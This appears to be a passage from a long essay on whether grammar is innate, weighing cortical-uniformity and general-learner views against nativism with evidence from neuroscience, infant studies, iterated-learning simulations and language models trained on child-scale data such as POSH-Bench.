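Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, dispute the first step. They note that after forty years neuroscientists still hadn't agreed on what the common algorithm was. They also list many differences between cortical areas. About three quarters of the inhibitory neurons in the primary visual cortex belong to one family, while a different family is the most common in the prefrontal cortex. Some prefrontal neurons have up to 23 times as many spines, the tiny bumps where neurons receive signals, as their counterparts in the primary visual areas. Even where two areas look the same under a microscope, chemical tags on their cells could guide the last stage of wiring differently.

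Byrnes accepts that cortical areas differ but counts the differences as settings and architecture, so the disagreement is partly about how much two circuits can differ and still run "the same algorithm". As a rough test, he suggests that a researcher who fully understood one area should be well on the way to understanding any other. Marcus and colleagues expect that researcher to need a catalogue of building blocks.

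Their provisional catalogue includes recognising patterns, holding items in working memory, putting events in order, and binding a variable such as "subject" to a particular word. All of these could serve many kinds of task, and none is a rule of grammar. They also suggest that humans may have adapted older circuits for combining symbols or building nested structures, which is close to Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch's proposal about recursion. Still, a cortex could be made of many different building blocks without having any that serve only language.

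The cortex could be uniform and still not learn from scratch. A company can ship two copies of the same network, one already trained on text and the other on pictures. Evolution might likewise have given each area of a uniform cortex different starting connections. This seems coherent, though Byrnes says he can't see how the cortex could be uniform without learning from scratch. A better objection is that the genome is too small to list the connections one by one. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and a one-gigabyte genome would hold eight billion bits, which leaves more than 12,000 synapses for every bit. A short genetic rule could still set a great many connections at once. The argument from uniformity to learning from scratch therefore also depends on the arguments about genome size and random wiring.

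Zhu describes another possibility, that areas of cortex might develop as stem cells do. Stem cells start out much alike and turn into skin or muscle depending on their surroundings. Areas of cortex might also start out alike, with each switching on an inborn programme for vision or hearing when the matching input arrives. This would explain the most famous evidence for uniformity. In 2000 Jitendra Sharma and colleagues reported that they had redirected the visual input of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, which then developed features of visual cortex and let the animals see. The experiment doesn't show whether the auditory cortex learned to process images or switched on an inborn programme for doing so.

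Marcus and colleagues add that the rewired cortex kept some of its auditory character and worked imperfectly. They also knew of nobody who had rerouted vision to an area as different as the prefrontal cortex. *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) objects that forced rewiring shows little about natural development, and points out that babies who suffer a stroke around birth often have lifelong disabilities.

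Skills that evolution could not have selected for are better evidence. Blind people can learn to read Braille, or to navigate by the echoes of their own clicks, using cortex that would otherwise process vision. These cases show that cortex can take on unfamiliar work, but not that it starts without any useful connections.

Nobody knows how many neuroscientists agree with Byrnes. When the organisers of *Survey on cortical uniformity* wrote to 135 experts, six replied.

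### Two kindred views

Cannell (2015) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, which describes a machine with three innate parts: a prior over possible programs, an initial measure of what is worth pursuing, and a general learning algorithm. The machine develops all its other software from experience. In Cannell's view, the brain likewise learns all its significant mental algorithms. Its innate parts are the machinery for learning and reward, a rough architecture, and a small library of simple circuits, which Cannell likens to a computer's operating system.

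Cannell relies heavily on the limits of what genes can specify. The genome can specify every connection in a worm with a few hundred neurons, but in a large brain it can only give instructions for building whole modules by repeating a simple pattern. The human primary visual cortex contains about 200 million neurons, but Cannell sees no reason to think it needed longer genetic instructions than a smaller area. He admits that designers can always "smuggle in" innate abilities through the prior, and expects only that the prior will be tiny compared with what the machine learns. But a tiny prior could still include a few principles of grammar, and by the 1990s Chomsky was proposing that little more than one operation was innate.

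Ellis and Solms (2017), in *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology*, are more categorical. They hold that development and genetics rule out any innate cognitive module in the neocortex, the large, mostly six-layered part of the cortex, including a device for acquiring language. Byrnes says their book comes closer to his hypothesis than anything else he has seen in the literature. *A hardwired neo-cortex* (Mall, 2018) summarises their view as a "soft-wired" neocortex, in which neurons compete to form circuits and experience determines which ones survive. Ellis and Solms do accept a rich set of innate motives, and inborn emotional systems shared with other mammals guide this process.

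In Mall's account, they respond to the poverty of the stimulus argument by saying that it overlooks how much stimulation a baby gets while bonding with its mother. That may well explain why babies pay attention to speech, but it doesn't explain how a child comes to reject "What will Selim sell his car and?", since bonding doesn't teach the child that such questions are ungrammatical.

### Piantadosi's argument from language models

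The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued in a 2023 paper that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. Models such as GPT-3 write fluent, grammatical sentences without having been given any rules of grammar. Piantadosi concluded that they had eliminated the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. He also treated the models as serious theories of how people know language, better than any that Chomsky's school had produced. If a general learner can learn grammar from text, the claim that grammar has to be built in is much weaker, regardless of how the cortex works.

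Katzir (2023), in *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition*, replied that these models had been trained on far more language than anyone encounters in a lifetime and still failed on restrictions that every 12-year-old has mastered. He also argued that they don't explain what languages have in common. Suppose "Gleeb boys smoke" meant that there are more boys than smokers. English can express this as "Boys outnumber smokers", but no known language has a word like "gleeb" that works the way "every" and "most" do. A learner with no bias against such words doesn't explain why languages lack them.

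The failures Katzir reports come from models of 2022 and 2023, and newer models could remove that part of his case. The point about "gleeb" doesn't depend on how good the models are, because a model could master English without explaining why no language has such a word. But this point supports innate grammar only if the pattern has no other explanation, such as what people need to communicate or how languages change. Even if Piantadosi's argument succeeds, it shows only that some general learner can acquire grammar, not that the cortex is one.

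### Why language ends up in the same places

Language occupies similar places in most people's brains, although a general learner might seem free to put it anywhere. It depends mainly on the left hemisphere in about 96% of right-handed people and 70% of left-handed people, according to *Where are aphasia theory and management "headed"?* (2017). Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues scanned 806 adults for *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data* (2022) and marked the tenth of each brain that responded most strongly to language compared with a meaningless control. The spot where these areas overlapped most fell within the marked tenth in 82% of the adults, or 90% when the researchers aligned the brains by the surface of the cortex. Cannell concedes that finding the same modules in the same places across brains seems to strongly favour evolved modules.

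Adult language areas are also highly selective, responding when people hear or read sentences but hardly at all during many other demanding tasks. A nativist would expect this selectivity from a mental organ for language.

Byrnes's framework can explain both facts with wiring, inputs and settings. In nearly everyone, genes guide the fibres that carry auditory signals to the same part of the temporal lobe. Long bundles of fibres connect nearby areas to frontal areas that help control the mouth, so these areas are well placed to learn speech. A small difference in settings, such as the bias towards fine perceptual detail that Bates and colleagues propose, could then favour the left side. Whichever side starts out slightly better would process more language, and the extra practice would increase its advantage. After years of this practice, its connections would be specialised almost entirely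 for processing sentences.

Reading shows that learning can produce this pattern. Literate adults have a patch in the left visual cortex that responds selectively to written words, and it lies in much the same place across readers. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so an area for it could not have evolved. Existing connections between vision and language probably determine where the patch forms.

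Language areas also vary more between people than averages suggest. *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* (2026) reports that four of ten people had an extra language patch in the prefrontal cortex that the other six lacked. These patches responded to language but not to a spatial memory test, while nearby patches did the reverse. An area can therefore become selective for language outside the standard locations. *The Extended Language Network* (2026) found language-selective patches in 95 of the 380 areas on one standard brain map, 64 of them on the left, so any language organ would be scattered across the cortex.

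Brain scans of children are consistent with both innate and learned accounts of language. Ozernov-Palchik, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Precision fMRI reveals that the language network exhibits adult-like left-hemispheric lateralization*, scanned 273 children and 107 adults as they listened to stories. Children aged four to six already favoured the left side of the brain as much as adults did, but their response to language and the coordination between their language areas kept growing stronger until late childhood. By the age of four, a child has heard millions of words, so the early preference for the left could be either learned or innate. Researchers have very few comparable scans of younger children.

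What children hear, or see signed, also affects how these areas develop. *Restricted language access during childhood affects adult brain structure* (2023) found differences in two left-hemisphere language areas among deaf adults who had little access to language as children. This finding is also compatible with nativism, because an innate organ might need language to grow properly, as Chomsky always allowed.

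Brain damage is a harder test for nativists. *The cerebellum specializes for language* (2026) describes a 14-year-old girl who was born without a left hemisphere and has no language impairment; her right hemisphere processes language instead. If grammar were innate only in the left cortex, she should lack it. A nativist can reply that both hemispheres have the innate structures for grammar, since the areas that take over are usually the mirror images of the missing ones. Ozernov-Palchik and colleagues suggest that the right hemisphere may lose the ability to take over language with age because it takes on other functions, such as processing faces and tones of voice.

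The girl's cerebellum is hard to explain with a simple version of the learning account. The right side of the cerebellum normally exchanges signals with the left side of the cortex, which she doesn't have. Yet language responses in her right cerebellum were arranged much as they are in other people (a correlation of 0.72). Byrnes believes the cerebellum also learns from scratch, so he would have to explain this arrangement by other inputs or by innate settings within the cerebellum.

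Anyone who explains stable locations in this way concedes a good deal to nativism. Genes would reliably create a place suited to language, send it the right inputs and perhaps tune how it learns. Chomsky's claim that language grows according to an inborn plan would be partly right, even if the plan contained no grammar. Nativists who think of Universal Grammar as a set of constraints on development could accept nearly all of this. They would still disagree with Byrnes about whether any of these innate settings exist specifically for grammar. Brain scans can't show whether they do, because an area that is highly selective for language may have become selective through settings that are useful for many things.

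### How complicated the settings may be

Byrnes does not claim that the innate part is simple. His definition would allow even 50,000 different learning algorithms in the cortex. He cites a 2016 map by Matthew Glasser and colleagues that divides the cortex into 180 areas, and admits that their connections and settings could be complicated.

Byrnes expects the learning algorithm itself to be fairly simple, because people have invented quantum mechanics, which has nothing to do with anything their ancestors faced. He can see how an algorithm might do this by relying on very general facts, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things, but not how a tangle of special-purpose tricks would. This argument is about science, though, and a general algorithm for science could coexist with a few special settings for grammar.

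A commenter on Byrnes's post doubts that learning everything from scratch is practical and points to image recognition. Networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer did poorly at recognising images. Engineers got much better results from convolutional networks, which have a built-in assumption that nearby pixels are related. Byrnes replies that convolutional networks still learn from scratch, only with a stronger prior. He is right by his own definition, but the networks' designers had to choose that prior.

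Byrnes suggests that designers of a brain-like AGI could copy many of the settings from neuroscience, and that some would turn out to be unnecessary. Infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage, and people can hold a job without a cerebellum. The commenter eventually agreed that a program learning from scratch could end up working much like a brain, though it might take longer without evolution's shortcuts. That delay could matter a great deal for language, because a child has only a few years and a limited number of sentences to learn from.

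## The case for a general learner with modest innate biases

A child with so little time to learn a language would benefit from inborn help in finding the right evidence. On a middle view between the nativists' and Byrnes's, this help is most of what evolution provided. Genes largely determine the timing of learning, what a child pays attention to and what she finds rewarding, which are the last three of the six ways to be innate. General learning machinery does the rest. This view is close to Byrnes's because the brainstem and hypothalamus could supply much of the help, but it doesn't require the cortex to start out useless.

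### Speech addressed to the infant

Reynolds describes the infant's inborn bias towards speech addressed to her as a hyperprior, which here means a prior about which evidence to trust. One simple way to write it is to give each thing the child hears, dᵢ, a weight wᵢ:

P(h | d) ∝ P(h) × P(d₁ | h)^w₁ × P(d₂ | h)^w₂ × …

The child learns nothing from a sentence with a weight of 0, and a sentence with a weight of 2 counts as if she had heard it twice.

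Reynolds builds the account on active inference, a theory in which the brain predicts its sensations and then either corrects the prediction or acts to make it come true. An infant who trusts her mother's speech will come to expect those sounds and adjust her own voice until it produces them. The same bias would then explain both listening and imitation, without a separate system for copying. It would also fit easily into the Steering Subsystem described in Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which Reynolds cites.

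Some blind people navigate by echoes, a complex skill that general brain systems can produce. Reynolds uses this example against Pinker and Bloom, who infer from the complexity of language that it evolved by natural selection. In the earlier *What echolocation does and doesn't mean for language*, Reynolds uses the same example against a popular comparison with bats, which holds that humans must have evolved their language faculty by natural selection because bats evolved their sonar that way. But humans can echolocate too, and evolution can't have selected them for it. Either the comparison fails, or it suggests that language, like human echolocation, is a by-product.

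The example of human echolocation shows that complexity alone doesn't prove selection. But few people learn to echolocate, and those who do usually need training, while nearly every child learns to talk. Reynolds uses the attention bias to explain this difference, and also to explain why other animals that learn their calls combine them in only limited ways.

Reynolds proposes three tests. One would measure what newborns prefer to listen to, and another would record their brain responses with near-infrared light shone through the scalp. The third is a computer simulation that varies how much weight the learner gives to different signals. The simulation could be the most informative, because a preference at birth doesn't show that it helps anyone learn grammar. If a simulated learner did just as well without giving some signals extra weight, that would count against the account.

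### What infants listen to

Newborns do prefer speech to some other sounds. In 2007, Athena Vouloumanos and Janet Werker found that babies a few days old sucked more on a pacifier to hear speech than to hear artificial sounds with similar pitch and timing. In 2010, Vouloumanos and colleagues found that newborns liked rhesus monkey calls just as much as speech, whereas three-month-olds preferred speech. The range of sounds that help infants form categories also narrows with age. At three and four months, speech and lemur calls both help infants sort pictures into categories, though speech played backwards does not, and by six months only speech helps.

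The bias is therefore too broad at first to count as a bias towards language, and experience probably narrows it. Even the newborns' preference may be partly learned, since they heard muffled speech in the womb.

Heinlein, Boyce and colleagues point out that infants also prefer, from early on, the way adults speak to babies over the way adults speak to each other. Speech to babies is higher and more melodic, with exaggerated differences between sounds, and computer models learn speech sounds more easily from it. But *Understanding why infant-directed speech supports learning* notes that researchers have mostly measured the preference without explaining how it guides attention and learning from moment to moment.

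The best-known experiment on whether infants need a live speaker is Kuhl, Tsao and Liu's *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (2003). Young infants can tell apart the sounds of all languages, but between six and twelve months they get much worse at distinguishing foreign ones. Over four weeks, American nine-month-olds had twelve 25-minute sessions in which Mandarin speakers read to them and played with them. A control group had the same sessions in English. The researchers then taught the infants to turn their heads when a repeated Mandarin syllable changed to a similar one that English speakers find hard to distinguish from it. The Mandarin group scored 65.7% and the English group 56.7%, where chance was 50%. After five hours of Mandarin, the American infants did about as well as infants in Taiwan who had heard it all their lives.

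Other infants saw and heard the same speakers, books and toys on DVD, or heard only the sound. They did no better than the English group, even though they heard about 50% more Mandarin syllables than the infants who had met the speakers. This is good evidence that learning depends on more than the amount of speech an infant hears, but it doesn't show what the live speakers added. Observers rated the infants' attention at 3.5 out of 5 with live speakers, 2.8 with video and 1.5 with sound alone. Lower attention may explain why infants learned less from recordings, although those who watched the video paid much more attention than those who only listened, and learned no more. Each group had only 10 to 15 infants by the end, and the test covered one pair of consonants and no grammar.

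Infants can learn some other things from recordings. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes studies in which videos restored infants' ability to tell apart faces of other races, and a CD played at home restored their sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms. Live company may therefore matter more for speech than for faces or music, as Reynolds would expect, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

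Children who are rarely spoken to are a harder case for Reynolds. Marisa Casillas, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson recorded ten young children in a Tseltal Mayan village in Mexico and found that people spoke to them for less than four minutes an hour. The children still seemed to babble, say their first words and combine words at the usual ages. Reynolds could reply that a strong enough bias lets children learn a lot from a few minutes of speech. Or children may learn a lot by listening to other people's conversations, in which case the bias would matter less than Reynolds thinks.

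### Timing and reward

The psychologist Elissa Newport's "less is more" hypothesis, proposed in 1990, holds that children learn languages better than adults partly because they remember less. An adult can memorise a whole phrase with its meaning and never notice how it is put together. A child who retains only small pieces of sound and meaning has fewer ways to match them, so she finds the parts sooner. Newport's evidence came partly from deaf adults who had used American Sign Language for decades. Those who began after age 12 had more trouble with the internal parts of complex signs than those who had signed from birth, but no more trouble with basic word order.

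Elman's network with the fading memory learned in a similar way, and researchers have since tried the idea in modern language models. But Newport's results with signers don't show that memory is why late learners do worse. A nativist would expect the same result if an innate language faculty works best in early childhood. And *What enables human language?* (Arnon, Carmel and colleagues, 2025) reports that infants also pick up chunks longer than a word, such as "Ididit", and break them up later. If starting with wholes helps children find the parts, remembering less may not be such an advantage.

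Arnon and colleagues put more weight on reward. Babies babble without anyone rewarding them for it, and deaf babies babble aloud too, although their babbling doesn't develop normally. Young zebra finches also practise without outside rewards, and they copy songs poorly when experimenters block dopamine receptors in a part of the brain involved in learning from reward. Humans also have an unusually strong drive to share information for its own sake. Apes who have learned signs from people use them mostly to ask for things. (Such drives may also affect what people come to value, which is a separate question.)

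Baboons don't normally pass on a communication system by copying one another. But when experimenters rewarded them for reproducing random visual patterns, and gave each baboon the previous one's attempts to copy, the patterns became more orderly as they passed along the chain. For patterns this simple, the main obstacle seems to have been the lack of a reason to copy rather than an inability to produce structure.

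Other people's reactions may also guide learning. Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025), in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, argue that statistical learning combined with feedback can explain much of language learning without biases specific to language. Adults seldom correct children's grammar, but they nod, look puzzled or ask what the child meant. In three experiments they cite, people learning an artificial language needed feedback to master alternations like "Mary gave the book to John" and "Mary gave John the book". This weakens the nativist claim that children get no information about their errors. Feedback is less useful for explaining why children never make certain errors, since nobody can react to an error the child hasn't made.

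### How weak biases become strong universals

*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes simulations that cast doubt on the idea that if all languages share a feature, children have a strong innate bias towards it. In the simplest version, the first learner hears some sentences, works out a grammar and produces new sentences. The next learner hears only those sentences, and so on down a chain, in a process Kirby calls iterated learning.

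Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what happens when every learner follows Bayes' rule. The answer depends on how she chooses a grammar after working out how probable each one is. Suppose she samples, so that she adopts a grammar with a probability of 70% seven times out of ten. In the long run, each language will then turn up exactly as often as the learners' prior says it should. The reason is that if parents' languages follow the prior, their children's will too:

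Σ_d P(h′ | d) Σ_h P(d | h) P(h) = Σ_d P(h′ | d) P(d) = P(h′)

The inner sum is the chance that a child hears the data d from a parent whose language follows the prior. The outer sum is the chance that she then adopts language h′, which equals the prior probability of h′. Griffiths and Kalish show that the chain converges to the prior from any starting point, as long as every language can eventually give rise to every other. This result supports the nativist case, because it means that a near-universal feature requires an equally strong innate bias.

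The result is very different if each learner picks the most probable grammar. Suppose a language puts its verbs either before or after their objects, and speakers slip into the wrong order once in 20 sentences. Each child hears two sentences from one parent and starts with a 51% bias towards putting the verb first. If the two sentences agree, the child adopts their order. If they disagree, the evidence is even and the child's slight bias decides. A child of a verb-first speaker will switch only if both sentences are slips, which happens once in 400 times, while a child of a verb-last speaker will switch if at least one is a slip, which happens 39 times in 400. In the long run, 97.5% of generations will speak a verb-first language. A 99% bias would give the same figure. With three sentences, the evidence could never be even, so a 51% bias would make no difference.

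Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, found a similar effect in a slightly richer model. It has four meanings, such as four verbs, and four ways to express each, such as four past-tense endings. That makes 256 possible languages, of which only four use the same ending throughout. The learners' prior gave these four regular languages a combined probability of 2%. In the long run, they made up 58% of the languages learned when each learner heard ten examples, and 84% when each heard three. Rules survive when learners hear few examples because any example can teach the rule, whereas a learner has to hear an exception to pass it on. When some verbs were more common than others, the common ones stayed irregular more often, as they do in English.

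Whether this explains real languages depends on how children choose a grammar. Smith and Kirby argue in *Natural Selection for Communication Favours the Cultural Evolution of Linguistic Structure* that evolution would favour the conditions under which culture accounts for most of linguistic structure. A learner who picks the most probable grammar has the best chance of sharing her parents' language, but the usefulness of this strategy doesn't establish that children use it.

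Experiments with people confirm that small effects add up. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes studies in which adults learned an artificial language from the previous participant's output. Each adult changed it only slightly, but unpredictable variation gradually disappeared. But a chain of samplers with a strong prior could produce the same gradual change, so this doesn't settle which kind of learner people are. Real communities are also more complicated than chains. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* cites work in which people with different biases shared a chain, and those with the strongest biases had the most influence.

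### Languages that fit their learners

Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argued in 2008 that languages have adapted to human brains much more than brains have adapted to languages. Languages change within centuries, which is too fast for genes to adapt to their arbitrary details, and features that children find hard to learn tend to disappear. Kirby uses a similar idea against the nativists' appeal to Gold's theorem. The theorem concerns whether a learner could identify any grammar in a large class, but a child only has to learn a grammar that earlier children have learned. This argument doesn't extend to learning physics, because the laws of physics haven't adapted to learners.

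Arnon and colleagues use the gesture systems that deaf children invent to distinguish the linguistic structure one child can create from the structure that requires a community. In the United States, China, Turkey and Nicaragua, these children combine gestures in a consistent order, such as "grape" before "eat". When such children first came together in Nicaragua, they settled on a shared vocabulary and created a new sign language. Some structure appeared only when younger children learned the language from them. The first signers typically showed a ball bouncing down a hill with one movement, while later ones tended to use separate signs for the bouncing and the descent. The consistent order is good evidence of an innate contribution, but a theory in which each child supplies all of grammar has trouble explaining why the rest took generations to emerge.

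Cultural transmission may also affect which biases can evolve. In one simulation Kirby describes, genes determined each learner's prior, and learners who spoke like their neighbours had more offspring. One population could initially learn only one type of language, while another had no preference. In both, nearly everyone ended up speaking the same type, with only a very weak innate bias towards it. Because cultural transmission made weak and strong biases lead to the same languages, selection couldn't preserve the strong ones against random mutation. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, by contrast, learning helped evolution make behaviour innate.

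Kirby concludes that innate constraints are probably either weak or not specific to language. This conclusion applies only to constraints that evolved to help people communicate, so it counts more against Pinker and Bloom's theory than against Chomsky's.

In a 2026 review of language diversity, human interaction and language models, Singh, Casillas and Allen conclude that the evidence doesn't fit a Universal Grammar with a lot of innate content. They still think it is worth asking what is innate, but want an answer that explains both how language learning varies and what stays the same.

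### Which grammar the child chooses

A nativist can accept nearly all of this and still ask why the child ends up with the right grammar. Suppose two grammars differ only over whether "What will Selim sell his car and?" is allowed, and they predict everything the child hears equally well. In the weighted version of Bayes' rule, each sentence the child hears then changes the probability of both grammars by the same factor, whatever the sentence's weight, so paying more attention to it can't help the child choose between them. Attention could help by leading the child to more informative sentences, but only if someone says them.

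Iterated learning doesn't remove the problem, because it needs a prior that makes some languages more probable than others. Dowman and colleagues found that when learners began with every language equally probable, no type of language came to predominate, and they conclude that human learners "cannot be 'blank slates'". A weak preference may be enough, but it has to favour the right grammar. A simple preference for regularity would seem to favour the wrong one here, since the more regular rule would let people ask about any part of a sentence.

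A better candidate is a tendency to look for tree structures, in which phrases contain smaller phrases. Arnon and colleagues describe an experiment in which preschool children learned nested sequences of meaningless patterns in as few as six trials, while macaques needed tens of thousands. This tendency isn't specific to language, and it would help explain why children move the "is" of the main clause when they ask a question. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* argues more generally that biases serving many kinds of tasks can have effects that appear only in language.

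But a preference for trees shapes how children generalise, so accepting it means giving up Reynolds's claim that selection targeted "what we notice, not what we compute". Accepting it also brings the middle view close to Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch, who allowed that recursion may have evolved for something other than language. And trees alone don't rule out the question about Selim's car, since they can represent both permitted and forbidden questions. How much more the child needs depends on how many grammars still fit the few million sentences she hears.

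## Whether a general learner can acquire grammar from a child's share of words

Researchers can now test this by training a language model with no built-in grammar on about as much language as a child hears, then checking which rules it has learned. If it learns the rules children learn, a general learner is enough for those rules. Otherwise, children have something the model lacks, which may or may not be specific to language.

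### A child's share

The largest language models can't show whether a general learner can acquire grammar from as few words as a child hears, because they learn from far more text. BabyLM (2026), an annual competition to train models on small amounts of language, cites Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model that learned from 1.4 trillion words. That is more than 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard. For a five-year-old who has heard 10 to 50 million words, the ratio is between 28,000 and 140,000. Lan, Chemla and Katzir, in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, assume that a child hears about 11 million words a year, which is at the high end of the estimates. At that rate, she would need 730 years to hear as many words as GPT-2 learned from, and 10,300 years for GPT-3.

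The main weakness in Piantadosi's argument from GPT-3 is the amount of training data, because nativists claim only that, without innate help, nobody could learn grammar from what a child hears.

Word count is a rough way to match a model with a child, because models usually go through the same text several times, while a child hears most sentences once. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, point out that a model that goes through 100 million words ten times gets much more out of them than the word count suggests. BabyLM's organisers have replied that people also remember what they have heard and can keep learning from it. That is plausible for a striking remark, but less so for the exact wording of millions of ordinary sentences.

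In other ways, the models get less than a child does. They are trained only on text, without tones of voice or any sight of what people are talking about. Yang and colleagues note that blind children learn language, so sight can't be essential, but those children still hear voices and handle objects.

### Removing the evidence

If a model trained on as many words as a child hears forms questions correctly, it may have learned the rule from other kinds of sentence or from the few that show it directly, such as "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?" To find out which, researchers can run an ablation test, in which they delete every sentence that shows the rule directly, train a new model on the rest, and test whether it forms questions correctly. If it does, the remaining sentences contained enough indirect evidence for the rule. If it doesn't, either there was too little evidence or the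 model couldn't learn from it.

Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald (2024) applied this test to a rare construction in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*. English speakers can say "a beautiful five days", even though "a" doesn't normally go with a plural noun. They trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on a corpus no larger than what a person might hear while growing up, after deleting every example of the construction from it. The models still learned it better than altered versions such as "a five beautiful days". Further deletions suggested that the models had generalised from more common relatives such as "a few days".

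A rule can therefore seem to have no evidence when there is plenty in related constructions. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) likewise found that models trained on child-scale data had learned a wide variety of constructions, including some hard ones. But nativists usually base their case on rules that seem to have no related constructions, rather than on phrases like "a beautiful five days".

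### POSH-Bench

Yang and colleagues built POSH-Bench to test four of those rules together. Each test item is a pair of sentences, only one of which is grammatical:

- **Question formation.** "Will the man who did read the book leave?" is grammatical, and "Did the man who read the book will leave?" is not.
- **Islands**, the parts of a sentence that a question word can't come out of. "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is grammatical, and "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not.
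- **Binding**, which determines whom words like "herself" can refer to. "The boy said the girl likes herself" is grammatical, and "The boy said the girl likes himself" is not.
- ***Wanna*.** "When do you wanna laugh?" is grammatical. "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not, although "Who do you want to laugh?" is.

The benchmark divides these into nine item types, with 500 sentence pairs each. A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher per-word probability to the grammatical sentence than to the other. Guessing would score 50%.

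The training texts contained 10, 30, 50 or 100 million words, with the largest representing an older child. In the three smaller texts, about three quarters of the words were speech, including parents talking to children, film dialogue and telephone calls. The rest was mostly simple writing, such as children's stories. Yang and colleagues also made filtered versions of these three texts, removing sentences that directly reveal the rules for questions and binding. The binding sentences made up only 0.067% of the text, even less than the question sentences. A check of 1,000 suspicious sentences for each rule found that the filter had missed none for questions and six for binding. The filter did not target islands or *wanna*.

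They trained three types of model. The transformers had the same design as GPT-2. The LSTMs were an older type of network that processes words one at a time and carries a memory forward. The third type, a 5-gram model, estimates each word's probability from only the four words before it, so it can't represent a clause inside another clause.

The transformers' average scores are below, as percentages. Where there are two figures, the first is for filtered text and the second for unfiltered.

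| | 10 million words | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million (unfiltered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 55.7 / 55.0 | 54.7 / 53.3 | 53.8 / 54.1 | 51.9 |
| Islands | 68.2 / 67.9 | 72.0 / 78.9 | 72.2 / 76.2 | 81.5 |
| Binding | 52.8 / 53.4 | 57.6 / 57.3 | 65.1 / 62.1 | 73.1 |
| *Wanna* | 77.7 / 64.9 | 70.1 / 61.5 | 84.9 / 75.2 | 92.1 |

With only 10 million words and no direct evidence, the transformers did better than chance on all four phenomena. This counts against the strict claim that no learner could make any progress on these rules without innate grammar. But their score on binding was 52.8%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

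More text helped with islands and binding, but not with questions, Chomsky's best-known example. The transformers trained on 100 million words did no better than guessing on questions. Those trained on Wikipedia did slightly better, at 59 to 61%, but much worse on *wanna*, which encyclopedia articles rarely contain.

Putting the direct evidence back made no consistent difference. Linguists have argued for decades about how many revealing questions a child hears, but that number hardly matters for these models. Small differences in the table mean little, because the two island scores at 30 million words are seven points apart even though the filter didn't target islands.

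After 10 million filtered words, the 5-gram model scored 60.7% on questions and 77.4% on *wanna*, at least as well as the transformers. The transformers' above-chance scores on those two phenomena are therefore poor evidence that they had learned anything about clauses, because counting short strings of words would do as well. Islands and binding provide better evidence, because even with 100 million words the 5-gram model scored only 64% on islands and 43% on binding, far below the transformers. With that much data, the LSTMs nearly matched or beat the transformers on both, but fell to 45% on questions.

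Even on islands and binding, the transformers did poorly on some types of sentence, which the averages don't show. Their score on pairs like "The boy said the girl likes herself" rose from 61% with 10 million filtered words to 91% with 100 million. But it rose only from 45% to 55% on pairs like "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", where the model has to ignore the girl because she is only part of the phrase "the girl's dad". The transformers did well from the start on questions like "What did the girl see whether he likes?", ranking them below the grammatical alternative 94% of the time. On questions like "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?", they were right only 37% of the time with 10 million words and 65% with 100 million.

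The island results also depend on the test. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined GPT-2 models trained on BabyLM's child-oriented text. By their stricter standard, Yang and colleagues report, models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn two of the three kinds of island in POSH-Bench.

Children improve much faster. In the experiments Yang and colleagues collected, children's scores on question formation rose from 38% before about age four and a half to 80% by age six. On binding, they rose from 57.5% at four to 89.4% at six. The children had to produce sentences or act them out, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with the models'. The younger children's low score on questions doesn't mean that they used the wrong rule, since they never made the mistake of moving the first "is".

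Much more text helps. The original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes, scored 95% on islands and 79% on questions. GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on all nine types of item, from 91.6% on *wanna* to 100% on one type of binding. Yang and colleagues used a different test for GPT-5.4, asking it directly which sentence was grammatical, and it had probably learned from linguistics papers that discuss these rules. Still, it could apply the rules to new sentences, and nobody had programmed them in. An engineer with trillions of words to train on therefore doesn't need to build in these rules, but one who wants an AGI to learn language as quickly as a child does may need to build in something.

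### Three biases that might help

On the middle view, candidates for that something include a tendency to look for tree structures and the short memory that Newport thought gave children an advantage. Yang and colleagues tested both in small transformers trained on 10 million words.

They tried the first idea in a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, the model first trained for 2,000 steps on strings of brackets in which every opening bracket must close later. This exposed it to nested structure before training on any English. In the strong form, a separate program worked out the grammatical structure of each training sentence. Training then pushed the model to connect words that were close together in that structure, even if they were far apart in the sentence.

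For the short memory, Yang and colleagues changed the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word affects the processing of the current one. They lowered the attention score of a word *k* places back by

k × 0.6ᵗ

where *t* increases by one with each pass through the text. When *t* is 1, a word ten places back loses 6 points, which cuts its influence about 400-fold. When *t* is 10, it loses only 0.06 points, which hardly matters. The model thus starts with a short memory that gradually lengthens, like Elman's.

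The strong tree bias improved scores the most on three broad tests of grammar, and the short memory came second. On POSH-Bench, the gains were smaller and less consistent, and no bias helped with everything. The strong tree bias helped with questions and binding but not with islands. Brackets and short memory together helped with islands.

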